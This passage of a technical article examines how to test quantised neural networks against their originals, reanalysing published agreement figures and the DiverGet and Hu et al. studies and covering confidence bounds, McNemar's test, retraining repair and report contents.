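(llama.cpp has two 5-bit and two 4-bit formats. The table gives the newer one of each.)

On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, the copies with at least 4 bits scored between 33.8% and 43.6%. On Winogrande, where it picks which of two nouns a sentence refers to, all copies scored between 26.4% and 32.9%.

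Correctness agreement can't exceed the original network's accuracy, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that quantisation changed much. Dividing agreement by the original's accuracy gives the share of correct answers the copy kept, which is easier to interpret than agreement alone. The 6-bit copy of Mistral had an agreement of only 43.6% on HellaSwag, but the original's accuracy was 45.7%, so the copy kept 95% of the original's correct answers. On ARC it kept 84% (68.2% out of 80.8%).

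*The Illusion of Equivalency* also treats the shortfall from 100% as a flip rate, so that the 68.2% for Mistral becomes 31.8% of decisions changed. This is a mistake because the shortfall includes questions that both models got wrong, and on those they may have chosen the same wrong option. The 6-bit copy had an accuracy of 71.0%. Only the original model was right on 12.6% of the questions (80.8 − 68.2), only the copy was right on 2.8% (71.0 − 68.2), and both were wrong on the other 16.4%. The flip rate is therefore between 15.4% and 31.8%.

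The baseline also has a problem. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on ARC fell from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits, but only by a further 0.8 points, to 62.0%, at 4 bits. A 4-bit grid is 17 times as coarse as an 8-bit grid covering the same range of values, so if rounding had caused the loss, most of it should have come between 8 and 4 bits. A difference in how the researchers ran the original model, such as another prompt format, would explain the pattern better.

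The Vicuna results on Winogrande raise the same doubt. The original and the 6-bit copy both had an accuracy of 52%, but their correctness agreement was only 29.4%, close to the 27% expected of two unrelated models with that accuracy. Yet *TopoQuant* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copy and the original gave the most weight to the same word of the prompt 99% of the time. Two models so alike internally seem unlikely to answer almost independently.

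The published figures for *Cohen's kappa* are inconsistent too. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Here P_o is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and P_e is the share expected if the two models were unrelated. For Mistral's 6-bit copy on HellaSwag, the accuracies and the correctness agreement give a kappa of 0.88, which matches the published value. On ARC they give 0.58, but the paper reports 0.76. The range from 20% to 60% follows from arithmetic and holds despite this mismatch, but the measured results are weak evidence of how much 8-bit or 6-bit quantisation changes a model.

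### How much a count can prove

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent random follow-up inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%,

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, and it would then take about 4,750 tests in total to get back to 0.1%. The tester has to plan for this in advance. Anyone who keeps adding tests until the limit looks good enough will sometimes accept a network that should have failed.

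The calculation requires independent tests, and follow-up inputs from the same source are not independent. If the 3,000 inputs are 50 versions each of 60 photographs, and every version of a photograph passes or fails together, the tester has in effect run 60 tests, and the upper limit is 4.9%. Resampling whole photographs works when there are some failures, but it doesn't help when there are none, because every resample also has none. The simplest solution is to make one follow-up input from each of 3,000 sources.

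The 0.1% limit also applies only to the mixture of transformations and settings from which the tester drew. Failures found by a search can't provide such an estimate, and a search that finds no failures doesn't support the limit either, because it did not draw its inputs independently.

When there are both new errors and corrections, the question is whether the difference could be due to chance. In the earlier example of 1,000 follow-up inputs, quantisation introduced 30 new errors and made 10 corrections. *McNemar's exact test* uses only these 40 inputs, since the others were right for both networks or wrong for both. If quantisation were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, each of the 40 would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is

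p = 2 × [C(40,0) + C(40,1) + … + C(40,10)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0022,

where C(40,k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from 40. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the quantised network really is less accurate on these inputs.

The net loss is 20 inputs in 1,000, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 points, so a small p-value doesn't mean a large loss. The test can also miss harm. With 30 new errors and 30 corrections, it would give p = 1 even though 30 previously correct answers are now wrong, so the new-error rate needs its own interval. For the earlier rate of 3.2% (30 of 930), that interval is about 2.3% to 4.6%. Both intervals again assume one follow-up input per source.

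### Post-training quantisation or quantisation-aware training

A developer choosing between the two main quantisation methods might start with DiverGet's results. Haj Yahmed and colleagues conclude that quantisation-aware training can be less robust than post-training quantisation under natural distortions. This is surprising, since quantisation-aware training should preserve accuracy better. They attribute the result to the method fitting the rounding closely to the training data, which makes it work badly when inputs look different.

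The divergence rates below come from the particle-swarm search, and the first two columns of numbers give the disagreements on untransformed test inputs:

| Network and image | Untransformed: post-training | Untransformed: quantisation-aware | Search: post-training | Search: quantisation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN, Pavia | 136 | 1 | 24.96% | 16.42% |
| SSRN, Salinas | 0 | 40 | 3.60% | 13.92% |
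| HybridSN, Pavia | 0 | 1 | 16.97% | 20.08% |
| HybridSN, Salinas | 0 | 10 | 9.35% | 11.42% |

Three of the four rows support the conclusion. In the first row, SSRN on Pavia, the copy made by post-training quantisation diverged more. This doesn't seem to depend on the search method, because random sampling, the genetic algorithm and DiffChaser all rank the two copies in the same order as this table in every row.

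In every row, the copy that diverged more under distortion had also disagreed more often with the original on untransformed inputs. This counts against the unfamiliar-data explanation, since the untransformed inputs come from the same images as the training data. A simpler reading is that one copy in each pair already differed more from its original, and the distortions made this easier to see. But in two of the rows, the difference on untransformed inputs is only 1 or 10 among tens of thousands.

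Hu, Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, the published version of the study that supplied the evidence on margins. In 10 of 12 comparisons, quantisation changed accuracy no more after quantisation-aware training than after standard training. For a CIFAR-10 network converted to 8 bits with CoreML, the average change fell from 0.89 percentage points to 0.05. One of the two exceptions was the same network converted to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, the tool DiverGet's developers used, where the average change rose from 0.20 points to 0.77.

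The two studies also measured different things. Hu and colleagues trained a network with simulated rounding and compared it with its own quantised copy, so both had the same training. Haj Yahmed and colleagues appear to have compared the quantised copy with the ordinary original. Any change caused by the extra training would then count as divergence, even if it was an improvement. They do not report which network was right when the labels differed.

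DiverGet's comparison is the relevant one for a developer whose software depends on the original network's answers. Going by its figures, quantisation-aware training would be the better choice for SSRN over a city like Pavia, and post-training quantisation would be better in the other three cases. But the 136 disagreements on ordinary Pavia data are a reason to check the conversion first. Repeating post-training quantisation with a different calibration sample takes little effort and might remove the problem.

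If correct labels matter more than matching the original network, the developer should compare the two quantised copies with each other, using one randomly transformed input per source and transformation settings that match real flights. Suppose that, out of 2,000 inputs, only the post-training copy is wrong on 18 and only the quantisation-aware copy is wrong on 9. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.12, so the results don't establish that either copy is better. If both copies meet the limit on new errors, post-training quantisation is the sensible choice because it needs no retraining.

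### Repair by retraining

Haj Yahmed and colleagues suggest that difference-inducing inputs could be used to repair a quantised network more quickly than training it again from scratch. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They added the disagreements to the training data, trained the original for another 5 or 10 passes through that data, quantised it again and counted disagreements on the ordinary test set:

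| Network | Before | After | Old ones remaining | New ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 15 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| LeNet-5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| NiN | 540 | 401 | 47 | 354 |
| ResNet-20 | 536 | 480 | 100 | 380 |
| LSTM | 13 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GRU | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3,834 | 3,324 | 2,230 | 1,094 |
| ResNet-50 | 469 | 462 | 24 | 438 |

(Each count is the number of test inputs on which at least one of the network's quantised copies disagreed with it.)

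Retraining removed most of the old disagreements for every network except DenseNet-121, but it introduced many new ones. The total still fell for seven of the eight networks, by about a quarter for NiN, so the results in Hu and colleagues' table are slightly better than their conclusion that retraining fails to reduce the total.

However, the retraining data seems to have included the test images used to count disagreements afterwards. A network should do better on images it has just trained on, so the disagreements that disappeared are weaker evidence about new images than results on the rest of the test set. Before retraining, ResNet-50 disagreed with at least one copy on 469 of 8,154 photographs, or 5.8%. Afterwards, it did so on 438 of the 7,685 photographs that had caused no disagreement before, or 5.7%. Outside the repair set, retraining therefore seems to have changed which photographs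 caused disagreements without making disagreements rarer.

DenseNet-121 shows why the cause should be found first. After retraining, disagreements with the 8-bit CoreML copy fell from 2,035 to 7, but disagreements with the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copy rose from 2,830 to 3,319. Both copies came from the same retrained network, so the remaining problem probably lies in how TensorFlow Lite converts it, and more training data is unlikely to fix that.

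Hu and colleagues suggest combining several networks as an alternative, but admit that this takes more storage, which is what quantisation was meant to save. A tester who still wants to try retraining should:

- use only valid follow-up inputs, because an upside-down 6 with the label "6" teaches the network a mistake;
- keep some sources and settings out of the repair set, and measure the result only on those;
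- compare the new quantised copy with the old original as well as the retrained one, since retraining can make the pair agree by changing the original's answers.

### Setting the threshold and writing the report

Testers should write down the acceptance threshold before running the first test. Otherwise, they may see a new-error rate of 3.2% and settle on a limit of 4% so that the network passes. The right limit depends on how often the network will receive such inputs and how much harm a mistake does. If a camera takes 10,000 blurred pictures a day and the original network gets nearly all of them right, a new-error rate of 0.1% means about ten additional mistakes a day. That may be trivial for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for detecting pedestrians.

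The tester should compare the whole confidence interval with the limit on new errors. If the 95% interval is 2.3% to 4.6%, the quantised network passes a limit of 5% and fails a limit of 2%. A limit of 3% falls inside the interval, so the result is inconclusive and the tester needs a second batch, whose size was also fixed in advance. One overall limit is rarely enough, because a network can pass on average and still fail badly under fog. Each important transformation needs its own limit, as does any dangerous confusion, such as mistaking an ambulance for an empty road.

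The final run should take place on the device that will use the network, because different hardware and software can change a prediction when the top scores are nearly tied. Published studies often don't do this. Haj Yahmed and colleagues chose their networks with drones in mind but tested them on rented cloud machines with two processor cores. Hu and colleagues ran the TensorFlow Lite copies on a server processor and the CoreML copies on a laptop, although both formats are mainly for phones.

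A test report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the run and reach the same decision:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Precision format | Bits for weights and for activations, quantisation method, calibration sample, conversion tool and its version |
| Transformations | Each transformation, its range, any combinations, and the random seed |
| Validity rate | The automatic filter and its threshold, the share of inputs that passed it, and the share that people accepted in the audit |
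| Sources | How many, how the tester chose them, how many dropped out because a network already mislabelled them, and the number of follow-up inputs from each |
| Sampling method | Random or search, and for a search, the fitness function and the number of attempts |
| Hardware and software | Device, program and version, batch size, and the noise floor measured on the follow-up inputs |
| Results | New errors, corrections and shared errors for each transformation, with intervals |
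| Acceptance threshold | Each limit, the date on which the tester fixed it, the planned number of tests, and any later change with the reason for it |
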